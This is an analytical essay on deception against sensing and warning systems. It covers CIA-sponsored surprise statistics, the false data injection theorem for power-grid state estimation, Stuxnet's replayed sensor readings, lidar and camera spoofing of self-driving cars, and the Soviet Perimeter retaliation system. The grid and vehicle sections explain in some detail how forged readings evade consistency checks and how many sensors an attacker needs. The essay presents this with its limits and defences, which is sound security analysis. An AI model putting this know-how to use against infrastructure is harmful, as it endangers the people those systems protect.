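A few famous deceptions are a poor basis for a general rule, partly because they are famous for having worked. *Deception Maxims*, a separate study sponsored by the CIA in 1980, compared principles such as Jones's Lemma with a larger collection of historical cases. Surprise followed in 129 of the 138 cases with deception (93 percent) and in 27 of the 86 without it (31 percent). It also followed in 24 of the 26 cases with false alerts before the real attack and in 132 of the 198 without them. In the 23 cases with both deception and false alerts, surprise always followed.

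These totals are enough to separate the two effects.

| | Cases | Surprise followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and earlier false alerts | 23 | 23 (100%) |
| Deception without false alerts | 115 | 106 (92%) |
| False alerts without deception | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Neither | 83 | 26 (31%) |

The evidence that false alerts contribute to surprise is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the cases with false alerts also involved deception, which was usually followed by surprise with or without them. Nine of the 138 deceptions failed, all in cases without earlier false alerts. If false alerts made no difference, all nine failures would still fall in those cases by chance about 18 percent of the time. Conditioning may well work, as it did in the Channel, but these figures are little evidence for it. Only three cases had false alerts without deception, too few to show what the alerts do on their own.

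The difference between 93 and 31 percent is much too large to be due to chance, but the way the cases were chosen matters more. The collection built on the work of Barton Whaley, a historian of deception who was looking for examples of surprise and stratagem, so the cases are not a random sample. Surprise followed in 70 percent of them, which is surely more often than in warfare generally.

This selection could distort the comparison in either direction. Failed deceptions may leave little trace, especially if the victim never noticed them, which would make deception look too successful. This alone could account for the whole difference only if the collection were missing about 270 failed deceptions, nearly twice the total number of deceptions it contains. A historian interested in surprise may also leave out ordinary attacks that involved neither surprise nor deception. Including them would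 lower the 31 percent and make deception look even more effective.

Even a fair sample would not prove that deception caused the surprise. Commanders with good intelligence, time to prepare and a capable staff are more likely both to attempt a deception and to surprise the enemy without one. Historians who know that a defender was surprised may also look harder for a deception to explain it. Researchers can randomly assign people to conditions when they study trust in automated advice, but they cannot do this with battles.

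Posey and Zesinger quote casualty figures from Whaley's set of 124 battles. For each attacker casualty, defenders suffered about 1.1 with neither surprise nor deception, 1.3 with deception alone, 2.0 with surprise alone and 6.3 with both. Deception seems to have helped mainly when combined with surprise, although the attackers who managed both may have been better soldiers. Military planners have nevertheless found this kind of evidence persuasive. A US Army manual on battlefield deception, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, bases its advice partly on maxims and historical evidence.

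Defenders avoided surprise in only nine of the 138 cases with deception, so if these figures are even roughly right, human judgment was a weak defence. But the figures don't show whether a fixed rule would have worked better. They also don't show how many of the defenders' channels the attackers controlled, since each case counts equally whether the defender had one compromised source or five reliable ones.

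## Consistent false readings in industrial control systems

An electricity grid's control centre collects readings from hundreds or thousands of meters and tests whether they are consistent with each other. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that someone who knows how the grid is connected and can change the right readings can introduce an error of any size and still pass this test. The proof shows that a particular check is bound to fail under these conditions, whereas historical cases can show only that agreeing sources misled people.

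### How to pass the grid's consistency test

Engineers work out the condition of a grid, which they call its state, from what the meters report, such as the power flowing along each line. The simplest version of the model is

z = Hx + e

Here x is a list of n unknown state values, z is a list of m meter readings, and e is the small random error in each reading. H is a table with one row for each meter and one column for each state value. Its numbers show how each reading depends on the state, and they follow from the layout and electrical properties of the lines. Meters outnumber unknowns, by about four to one in most of the grids that Liu and colleagues studied, so the readings can be checked against one another.

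A computer finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates what every meter should have shown if x̂ were correct. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings z and the calculated readings Hx̂. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the computer signals that at least one reading is bad. Engineers set the threshold by deciding how often ordinary meter noise may trigger a false alarm, so it is designed for accidental errors.

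Now let an attacker add a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. The theorem is that if a = Hc, where c is any list of changes to the state, the residual stays exactly the same. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This works because the readings would change by Hc if the grid's state really had changed by c. The false readings therefore match a possible state of the grid, and checking only whether they agree with each other gives no grounds for rejecting them.

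In a small example, two meters measure the flows on two lines, x and y, and a third measures the total, x + y. The true readings are 10, 5 and 15. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 14, the two line readings add up to 19 while the third meter still shows 15, a mismatch of 4. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 19, the mismatch disappears. In the notation above, c is (4, 0) and a is (4, 0, 4).

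The forgery also preserves the noise. If the original readings had been 10.1, 4.9 and 15.2, the mismatch would have been 0.2 both before and after the attack.

Grid engineers already knew that several bad readings could be consistent with one another, and they had developed methods to find such groups. Liu and colleagues pointed out that all these methods used the same residual test to decide whether bad readings were present, so forged readings that pass the test never trigger the search.

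In some of their simulations, Liu and colleagues injected false values 100 times as large as the real ones. An engineer would probably question such values, but the residual test does not check whether a value is plausible.

### How many meters it takes

Liu and colleagues tried the attack on computer models of five standard test grids. The largest has 300 buses (the points where lines meet), 1,122 meters and 299 state values.

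| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus grid | Meters the attacker must control |
|---|---|
| Any undetected error, at the easiest point | 4 |
| An error in one chosen value, leaving the others unchanged | Usually 10 or fewer, always under 40 |
| Errors in ten chosen values | 55 to 140 |
| Any undetected error, using meters picked at random | About 340 for a 60 percent chance |

The first three numbers are small because most meters respond only to what happens nearby, so a false value has to be consistent only with nearby readings. At the easiest point, the other 1,118 meters can all be accurate and untampered with and still not expose the forgery, because they would show the same readings if the false value were true. An ordinary computer of the time found the four meters in about a tenth of a second.

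The last row shows how much an attacker gains by choosing which meters to tamper with. Someone with access to a random tenth of the meters will probably achieve nothing, while someone who can choose any four may succeed.

The obvious defence is to prevent anyone from altering the readings of some meters. A second theorem by Liu and colleagues indicates how many need this protection, because an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct an undetectable attack. In the three-meter example, any two meters are enough for such an attack. The attacker could leave the total alone, raise the first reading to 14 and lower the second to 1.

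To rule out such attacks completely, the operator must therefore protect at least n meters. In the 300-bus grid, this is 299 meters, or 27 percent of the total. That many is enough if the chosen meters could determine the whole state on their own, because any false state would then require changing at least one protected reading. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad's *False Data Injection Attacks with Incomplete Information Against Smart Power Grids* cites earlier work that put the number as high as a third of the sensors. Protecting fewer meters can still block the easiest attacks, but the attacker can look for somewhere else to attack.

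### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs to know H and be able to change readings before the control centre uses them. Power companies normally keep their grid configurations secret, but Liu and colleagues noted that a commercial mapping system covered the power plants, major substations and high-voltage lines of North America.

In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) gave more weight to the obstacles. The grid's configuration changes frequently because of maintenance and breakdowns, and many meters are inside guarded substations. The theorem also relies on a simplified linear model that is less accurate for large grids. Experienced operators might notice a problem that the software missed.

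Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad argued that any realistic attacker has incomplete information. Switches open and close, engineers adjust transformers, and a line's electrical properties vary with temperature. An attacker who is wrong about H will add slightly wrong amounts, and the residual may reveal the attack.

In the three-meter example, an attacker might wrongly believe that the third meter registers only three quarters of the flow x. To add 4 to the first reading, this attacker would add 3 to the third, giving 14, 5 and 18, a mismatch of 1 that noise might hide. But adding 40 in the same way would give 50, 5 and 45, a mismatch of 10. Imperfect knowledge therefore does more to limit the size of the error an attacker can introduce than to prevent the attack.

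Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad also found a case where partial knowledge is enough for a perfect forgery. The flow along a line depends on the difference between the state values at its two ends. If the attacker divides the grid into two parts and shifts every value in one part by the same amount, the flows within each part stay the same. Only the flows on lines between the parts change, so the attacker needs to know the exact electrical properties of those lines alone. The attacker cannot choose each error separately but can make the shift as large as they like.

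An attacker may also be able to learn the pattern without a map. Someone who watched the three meters for long enough would notice that the third reading always equals the sum of the other two. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) examines the limits of such "blind" attacks. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) combines limited knowledge of the grid with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces forgeries and another is trained to detect them. The 2009 condition is still in use, and *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes the attacker knows H.

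Other recent defences check for flaws that the residual test misses. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) addresses small errors, and *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) addresses forgeries that contain too little noise. An attacker who adds Hc to real readings keeps their noise, but a neural network that generates readings from scratch has to imitate it. Too little noise is a useful clue for now, though an attacker who knows about it can try to make the noise more realistic.

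### When the honest sensors can outvote the others

Researchers in secure state estimation study whether a control system can recover the true state after an attacker has corrupted some of its sensors, without knowing which ones. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that this is possible in general only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

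If two pressure gauges on the same tank read 10 and 14, at least one of them is wrong. But the true pressure could equally be 10, with the second gauge corrupted, or 14, with the first corrupted. A third gauge that reads 10 shows that the true pressure is 10 if the attacker controls at most one gauge. If the attacker might control two, the two matching readings could both be false.

An uncorrupted majority of sensors is necessary but not always sufficient, because the sensors must also overlap enough in what they measure. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) showed in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that a system's state can be recovered despite s corrupted sensors if and only if it can still be determined after removing any 2s sensors. The number doubles because two different states can each fit the readings if a different set of s sensors is assumed to be corrupted,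 and only the sensors outside both sets can show which state is correct.

Detecting that something is wrong takes less redundancy. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) compares the problem to error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so the receiver can notice or repair mistakes. The table applies the paper's rule to a few simple arrangements without noise.

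| Arrangement | Corrupted sensors it can always detect | Corrupted sensors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors measuring the same thing | 1 | 0 |
| Three meters measuring x, y and x + y | 1 | 0 |
| Three sensors measuring the same thing | Up to 2 | 1 |
| Five sensors measuring the same thing | Up to 4 | Up to 2 |

The three power meters don't provide enough information to correct even one false reading, although the other two are accurate. When they show 14, 5 and 15, either the first or the second could be 4 too high, or the third could be 4 too low. Mishra and colleagues give a similar example with five sensors, two of them corrupted. Two sensors support one state, two support another, and the fifth would read the same in either case.

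Detecting a disagreement between sensors is useful only if someone takes it seriously. If two of a tank's three gauges are forged to read 14 and the third correctly reads 10, an attentive engineer would know that something was wrong. A rule that accepts any two matching readings would use the forged value and discard the correct one.

Noise makes even uncompromised sensors disagree slightly. Mishra and colleagues' method looks for a group of sensors whose readings remain consistent over a long enough period, but a missile-warning crew has only a few minutes of data.

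The designer must also assume a maximum number of corrupted sensors. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still makes this assumption and also assumes that the attacker never switches to different sensors. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many sensors an unknown opponent controls, just as nobody has one for the likelihood of deception.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

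The work on power grids is about deceiving software, but Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, was also meant to deceive people. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its purpose as reprogramming industrial controllers and hiding the changes from the operators. Stuxnet's target was the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enriched uranium.

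*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two very different attacks in Stuxnet's code. The earlier one was meant to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before it began, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in the controller, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose. The control-room screens and the automatic alarms both received the recording, so the operators would have seen nothing unusual and the alarms would not have gone off. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) also describes an early version that closed valves at Natanz.

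Separate pressure controllers could have foiled the attack by opening exhaust valves. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet recalibrated the controllers' sensors so that any pressure would read as normal. If so, the attackers had found and separately corrupted a second safeguard that took its own measurements.

A replay attack does not require a model like H. The recorded readings agree with one another and contain realistic noise because a real plant produced them. But a recording cannot reflect later events, such as an operator adjusting the plant, which is why some defences change the system at random to defeat a prepared attack. Software that looked for repetition could also have found the loop, because real noise never repeats exactly every 21 seconds.

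The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It suspended the normal control program, which left the last speed readings unchanged in the controller's memory. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so frozen numbers would have looked right. Langner found that this attack did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did.

Stuxnet first commanded the centrifuges to speed up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute, in an attack lasting 15 minutes. About a month later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again, which took 50 minutes. The attackers did not control the sound of the centrifuges, and Langner thinks that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets.

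It is unclear how well either attack worked. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. It describes Stuxnet as a reasonable but not certain explanation. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The code is good evidence of what the attackers wanted the operators to see, but there is no public account of what the operators saw or thought.

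The staff at Natanz would have had an innocent explanation for the broken machines, just as the American officer had one for the Japanese aircraft, which he took for expected bombers. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10 percent of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year. The control-room screens showed disconnected centrifuges as grey dots, which were so routine that two appear in an official press photograph from 2008.

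### Applying the result to missile warning

The mathematics carries over most directly to false messages about a missile's path. A coasting missile's position and velocity are six numbers that determine what each radar should measure, just as the state x determines the meter readings in a power grid. The equations are nonlinear, but an intruder who could write the messages from every sensor that should detect the missile could still choose six plausible numbers and calculate reports that agree.

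An intruder into a missile warning system would need different knowledge, though. H changes whenever a power line goes out of service, whereas gravity stays the same and the equations of missile flight are in textbooks. The hard part would be learning the message formats, the sensors' characteristic errors and any secret authentication keys.

A deceiver would prefer a false missile path that few sensors cover, just as an attacker would prefer the easiest point in a power grid. The total number of satellites and radars therefore matters less than the number that would detect a real missile on that path. One radar with a well-protected link could expose the forgery, but only if the path crossed its field of view and nobody had spoofed the radar itself.

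The grid theorem does not cover how hard it is to spoof a sensor. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, treat the manipulation of physical signals as a separate problem and point out that methods for detecting false data usually assume that the sensors measure the world fairly accurately. Dual phenomenology also helps most at this stage, because faking both a plume and a radar echo is much harder than changing two numbers in a database. The result that ten meters usually suffice therefore can't be used to estimate the difficulty of faking both signals.

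In a power grid, inconsistent readings trigger an alarm about the data, whereas under a corroboration rule in missile warning, a satellite report without a matching radar report only leaves the attack unconfirmed. A failed forgery might therefore attract less attention in missile warning, unless the crew investigates unconfirmed reports as possible deception.

The attackers at Natanz could record the normal readings they needed from the plant itself. An intruder in a missile-warning network could also record a quiet day and replay it to hide an attack. But nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack, so an intruder who wanted to fake one would have to make up the data or steal a simulation like the one that reached NORAD's screens in 1979.

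## False objects that cameras and laser scanners agree on

Researchers cannot test forgeries on a working missile-warning network, but they can test them on self-driving cars, whose sensors and software are much easier to obtain. Most of these cars combine sensors that work on different physical principles. A camera records colour and texture, but it cannot measure distance directly and works poorly in the dark. A lidar, or laser scanner, times the reflections of its own laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, but it picks up little colour or texture. Many cars also have radar, which measures speed and works in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture.

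Engineers combine these sensors mainly to detect objects more accurately. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that many researchers also regard the combination as a general defence against attack. If an attacker cannot reach every sensor at once, some fusion method could always rely on the sensor that still works. The reasoning behind dual phenomenology is similar. This argument shows that a suitable method exists, but not that the car uses it.

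### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, separate programs search the camera image and the lidar's laser points for objects, and the software then compares their detections. In a typical comparison, described in the computer security review *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), the software projects the box around the lidar's object onto the camera image and accepts a match if it overlaps the camera's box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide and offset sideways by 20 pixels, overlap by 80/120, or 67 percent.

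Early fusion combines the data before any program has detected an object. In one common design, the software works out which pixel each laser point falls on and attaches that pixel's visual features to the point. A single detector then searches the combined data.

Late fusion is closer to a corroboration rule, because an engineer can still see what each sensor reported. Cao and colleagues add that the hand-written rules engineers usually apply at this stage are easier to debug. Early fusion may be more accurate, but it produces a single assessment in which engineers can no longer separate the sensors' contributions. A deceiver then has to fool only one detector, and might do so with a strong enough forgery in one sensor's data.

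### Matching forgeries in 400 road scenes

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied whether early fusion would accept a false object present in both the camera and the lidar data. In the attack they imagined, someone near the road projects an infrared image of a car or pedestrian onto a surface, while a second device makes the lidar register matching points. The attacker must know roughly how the camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other. Both forgeries must also arrive in the same fusion cycle, and a typical lidar completes a scan in about a tenth of a second.

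Khan and Hasan used software to alter recordings from KITTI, a public collection of road scenes. They did not build either device or carry out a physical attack. In each of 400 scenes, they chose a plausible spot 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car, pasted a picture of an object onto the matching part of the image, and added a cluster of laser points at the same spot. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

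| False object | Scenes | Accepted | Success rate | Mean confidence when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83% | 0.56 |
| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan think the cars did better because they are larger and produce more laser points. This is plausible, but with 200 scenes of each kind, a gap of five percentage points or more would arise by chance about one time in six. The pedestrian result is also sensitive to the confidence threshold. The median confidence was 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to just above 0.56 would cut the success rate from 83 percent to about 42 percent. The cars had a median of 0.79, so most would still have passed.

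### Did the camera matter?

The detector was PointPillars, which Lang, Vora and colleagues (*PointPillars*, 2018) designed to find objects from lidar data alone. It can be the last stage of an early-fusion system if other software first attaches image features to the laser points and engineers train the detector to use them. Khan and Hasan describe such a system, but they do not identify the software that extracted the image features or explain how the combined model was trained. Their results refer only to a pre-trained PointPillars model. One of their illustrations shows a false pedestrian in the detector's output, which they attribute in the caption to the forged lidar data alone.

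Khan and Hasan's experiment may show only that false lidar data can fool a lidar detector, because they report no runs that separate the effect of the laser points from that of the pictures. Forging only the laser points, then only the picture, and then both in different places would have settled the matter. If the detector had accepted about 85 percent of the false objects from the laser points alone, the pictures would have made no difference. If it had accepted 20 percent from the laser points alone and 85 percent with both, agreement between the sensors would explain most of the effect.

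The way Lang and colleagues trained PointPillars may also have helped the false cars pass as real. To create more training examples, they pasted 15 recorded cars from other scenes into each training scene and labelled them as real. Khan and Hasan also took their false objects from other scenes, so a model trained by the original method would already have been trained to detect transplanted cars. This cannot explain the result for pedestrians, because Lang and colleagues did not paste any in.

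Khan and Hasan also do not report how often the same model detects real cars and pedestrians 20 to 40 metres away. If it detects 88 percent of real cars at that distance, it detected the false ones at the same rate.

In their companion review, Khan and colleagues list physical problems that the software version of this attack avoids. Sunlight and dust weaken a projected image, and a beam that is too strong can saturate the camera. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so an invisible projection needs much more power. A device that spoofs lidar must time its pulses precisely. Khan and colleagues conclude only that fusion would be vulnerable if an attacker could make the sensors produce such data. By the definitions used for missile warning, they tested false data injection and used the result to draw conclusions about spoofing.

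### When one sensor dominates

According to *SoK*, a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), fusion makes an attacker's job harder. Even two sensors of the same type may need different false signals. For example, different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different sound frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one may not affect another. But fusion can fail if one sensor largely determines the result.

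When software gives more weight to sensors it considers more precise, the effect of a false reading depends on how uncertain the other sensors are. Suppose a car combines position estimates from GPS and lidar, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty. If σ is 1 metre for GPS and 0.1 metres for lidar, GPS has about 1 percent of the weight, and a GPS reading that is wrong by 10 metres moves the combined position by about 10 centimetres. If the lidar's uncertainty rises to 3 metres, perhaps on a road with few landmarks, GPS has 90 percent of the weight and the same false reading moves the position by 9 metres.

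Shen and colleagues, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that one fusion method for self-driving cars let GPS dominate when the lidar and motion sensors were both very uncertain. A spoofer could then take over the position estimate. An attacker could wait for such a moment without touching the other sensors. Redundant sensors can also share a source of error, because electrical interference that travels along wiring can reach all of them.

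Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined whether attacks on sensors would change what a vehicle does. They concluded that a lidar forgery can generally create a false obstacle in a car with several sensors only if lidar dominates the fusion. They also found it difficult to create a false object less than five metres from a modern lidar, although an object usually has to be close to make a car brake hard. A more distant false vehicle might still work if it moved convincingly for long enough, because the car's software could predict that it was about to move into the car's path.

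### Tests with real objects and vehicles

Most of this research takes place on computers. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed, and only seven attacked fusion. Cao and colleagues tested a physical object on both a camera and a lidar in 2021, but they were trying to hide an obstacle rather than create a false one. They used a computer to alter the shape of objects such as traffic cones until the detectors missed them, then 3D-printed the results.

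Changing an object's shape affects both the image and the laser points, so the attacker need not synchronise two devices. A lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. At 20 random positions in a miniature road scene, the object evaded both camera and lidar 85 to 90 percent of the time. A simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

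Some of the driving software that Cao and colleagues attacked used hand-written rules to combine detections, so keeping the sensors' reports separate was not enough to prevent the attack. The printed object worked in much the same way as the metal-coated balloons in missile defence.

A mirror can create a false obstacle without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) introduced an attack in which a roadside mirror redirects the lidar's pulses towards a real object, such as the approaching car itself. Because the pulses take longer to return, the lidar registers an object beyond the mirror. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the materials at tens of dollars and say that the false object caused unnecessary braking in tests with a real vehicle. The attack was aimed at the lidar, but an ordinary mirror also reflects visible light, so a camera might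 see a car in the same direction.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to mislead real ground vehicles about their own position. The errors exceeded 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with all three positioning methods tested. These methods relied on lidar, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a second sensor would have caught the error.

Radar researchers have also found ways to make forgeries more consistent. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes an attack on vehicle radar that fakes an object's distance and speed together. R. V. Jones had recommended measuring speed to tell drifting metal strips from aircraft, but this attack fakes the speed too.

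*SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) simulated radar tracking of drones under three kinds of spoofing. It compared a program that matches each detection to the nearest track with one that averages nearby detections according to their probability. With spoofing, the tracks were 66 to 77 metres from the true paths. When the spoofing created false "ghost" drones, the nearest-track program's error was 66 metres and the averaging program's was 77. When the false detections drifted gradually away from a real drone, the averaging program did better by almost the same amount. A deceiver who knew which program a radar used could therefore choose the kind of spoofing that caused the larger error.

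Le and Le report an overall average error of 76 metres, but their six results average 72. They do not report a comparable error without spoofing, so it is unclear how much of the 66 to 77 metre error the spoofing caused.

### Checking whether an object is physically possible

A camera and a laser scanner can agree on an object that could not exist. Khan and Hasan added false laser points to each recording but left the original points in place. A real car would have blocked some of the laser pulses, leaving a gap in the points behind it. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, existing defences check for this kind of missing gap and for objects that behave inconsistently over time. An attacker who can edit the data could delete the points behind the false car, but one who has to spoof the scanner from the roadside would need to suppress real reflections as well as add false ones.

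Mirrors are harder to detect than injected pulses because the lidar receives its own pulses back. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, which makes injecting synchronised false pulses impractical, but a mirror returns the pattern intact.

Bouferroum and colleagues instead look for physical signs of reflection. Every false point must lie in the direction of the mirror, and the lidar cannot directly detect anything behind an opaque surface. The pulse also hits the mirror twice, so the false object looks dim. A mirror that reflects 80 percent of the light each time would return at most 64 percent of the normal signal.

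The defence software removed 96.31 percent of the false vehicle's points from nine recordings of the mirror attack on a real lidar. Of the points it removed, 98.30 percent were false, and it left 99.99 percent of the real points untouched. In a driving simulator, the undefended car stopped for the false obstacle and a following car crashed into it, but neither happened with the defence.

These are good results, but the defence was tested on recordings of the attack it was designed to stop. The method assumes a flat mirror that stands out from its surroundings and a false object that stays in view for several scans. Bouferroum and colleagues leave out curved or moving mirrors, bad weather and attacks that hide objects. The software also has to hold back suspicious points for at least half a second while it gathers evidence.

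Another check uses the physical relationship between two sensors. In *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019) compared a phone's gyroscope, which measures how fast the phone turns, with its magnetometer, which measures the phone's direction relative to a magnetic field. Sound can spoof the gyroscope and a magnet can spoof the magnetometer, but neither affects both. Even if an attacker replays a perfectly realistic recording through one sensor, its readings won't match the other's. The defence fails if the attacker controls both sensors and makes their readings match.

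### Distance, number of sites and rehearsal

A car compares its sensors using geometry that an attacker can also use to make forgeries match, as in the power-grid theorem. An attacker could misuse the equations of missile flight in the same way. A missile-warning system could also come to depend on one dominant sensor, especially where the others have poor coverage.

However, the success rates from cars do not transfer to missile warning. Khan and colleagues assume an attacker 10 to 100 metres from the vehicle, while many warning satellites are about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth, which is 360,000 times farther than 100 metres. For a light that spreads equally in all directions, the power needed to produce the same brightness increases with the square of the distance, or by a factor of about 130 billion. This is only a rough guide, because a satellite's telescope is much more sensitive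 than a car's camera and a laser spreads far less than an ordinary light. But devices built for the roadside clearly would not work at that distance. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *SoK* that projectors for spoofing cameras could cost less than $100, and lidar spoofers more than $1,000.

A car carries its camera and lidar close together, so one person beside the road can reach both. To fake a missile launch by spoofing, an attacker might have to mislead two satellites in different positions and a radar thousands of kilometres from either. In a car, the false signals must match to within a fraction of a second. The timing would not need to be as exact in missile warning, but the warning crew would have more time to notice a mistake.

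Distance protects much less against false data injection. Khan and Hasan altered stored data, so the closest equivalent in missile warning is an intruder who can alter sensor data at or before the correlation centre.

Attacks on cars are also much easier to rehearse. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker can buy or rent the target vehicle and study its software, and that designing this kind of attack typically takes thousands of rounds of adjustment on a computer. Two independent attempts, each with an 85.5 percent chance of success, would give a 98 percent chance of at least one success, but someone trying to fake a nuclear attack could not count on a second attempt.

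Engineers who test missile-warning software could run the comparisons missing from Khan and Hasan's experiment by simulating a false attack in the infrared data alone, in the radar data alone, and in both with paths that do not match. If the software confirmed any of these attacks, it would not really be checking that the two sensors agreed.

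## Machine judgment in warning systems: Perimeter and China

Under a two-sensor rule, people can still compare and interpret the sensors' reports. The Soviet Union and China have explored giving machines more of this work. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders, and some of them wanted sensors to trigger it without human approval. Chinese researchers are developing software that merges data from several sensors and decides whether it shows a ballistic missile. Neither government has published its rules, so the evidence comes from retired officials, a few documents and technical journals.

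### A signal that could unlock a launch

The Soviet command system gave machine-generated warnings a formal role even without Perimeter. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the country's leader could order a launch only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. Normally satellites had to detect the launches and radars had to confirm them. Because the satellites did not cover every launch area, radar alone could also produce the signal, but the criteria might then be stricter and the tracking time longer.

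Duty officers at higher command posts would probably have to confirm a satellite warning, but if the number of indications passed a certain minimum, the warning might go directly to the highest level of command. This saves time in a real attack. But an intruder injecting false data could easily add more missiles, which might let the false warning bypass the duty officers' check.

Even if the signal were forged successfully, leaders would still have to order a launch, and how much more evidence they would want is disputed. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected interviews with Soviet and American planners for the Pentagon. In one, General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said the aim was to be able to launch as soon as the system detected an attack. Radar would confirm the attack about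 14 minutes before the first impact. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the order took 13 seconds to arrive and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, less than three minutes would remain.

Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. If so, spoofing both satellites and radar would have produced only the preliminary command, but it might have led to a launch order if Korobushin was right.

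### What Perimeter does

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because leaders who wait for explosions before ordering a launch may be killed by them. Its rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos can launch without any action by their crews. The United States had a similar system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but someone had to press a button to launch the rocket.

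The 2001 chapter gives three conditions under which a command post could order retaliation without hearing from the country's leader. He must have authorised this in advance, probably when he issued the preliminary command. Sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and the equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with him. Podvig's 2025 account adds the loss of the General Staff's central command post to the last condition.

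If all three conditions hold, the decision passes to officers at a reserve command post. Podvig writes that the extent of their autonomy is unknown. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, told *Wired* that the system also had a timer. If sensors had registered an explosion but the line to the General Staff still worked, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down on the assumption that the leaders were alive.

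This arrangement could make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who doubts a warning can authorise the reserve post and wait, knowing that retaliation will still be possible if he is killed. Falcone and colleagues recommend something similar for the United States, based on a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander. The President could give a delayed launch order and cancel it if the warning proved false. They acknowledge that a deceiver might send convincing false signals through several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications so that the President could not cancel it. They think other communication links would probably survive, since no missiles would have hit them.

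### Whether Perimeter was ever automatic

Popular accounts often describe Perimeter as a "Dead Hand" that would launch missiles with nobody left alive to approve it. Korobushin, an important source for this, told Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that such a system was in place and that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it. When they asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who dealt with strategic weapons, also said the system had been operational.

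Four days later General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chiefs of the General Staff on strategy, gave Hines and colleagues a more confusing account. He first described rockets that would launch after seismic sensors detected a massive strike. Later in the interview he said the Soviet Union had considered an automatic system but rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

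Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He told Hines and colleagues that two senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If so, Korobushin had helped to stop the automatic system that he said existed. He may have been describing the design, or he may have wanted Americans to believe the system existed, since an automatic system deters only an enemy who knows about it. His interview also survives only as a summary from notes, whereas Danilevich's comes from a tape.

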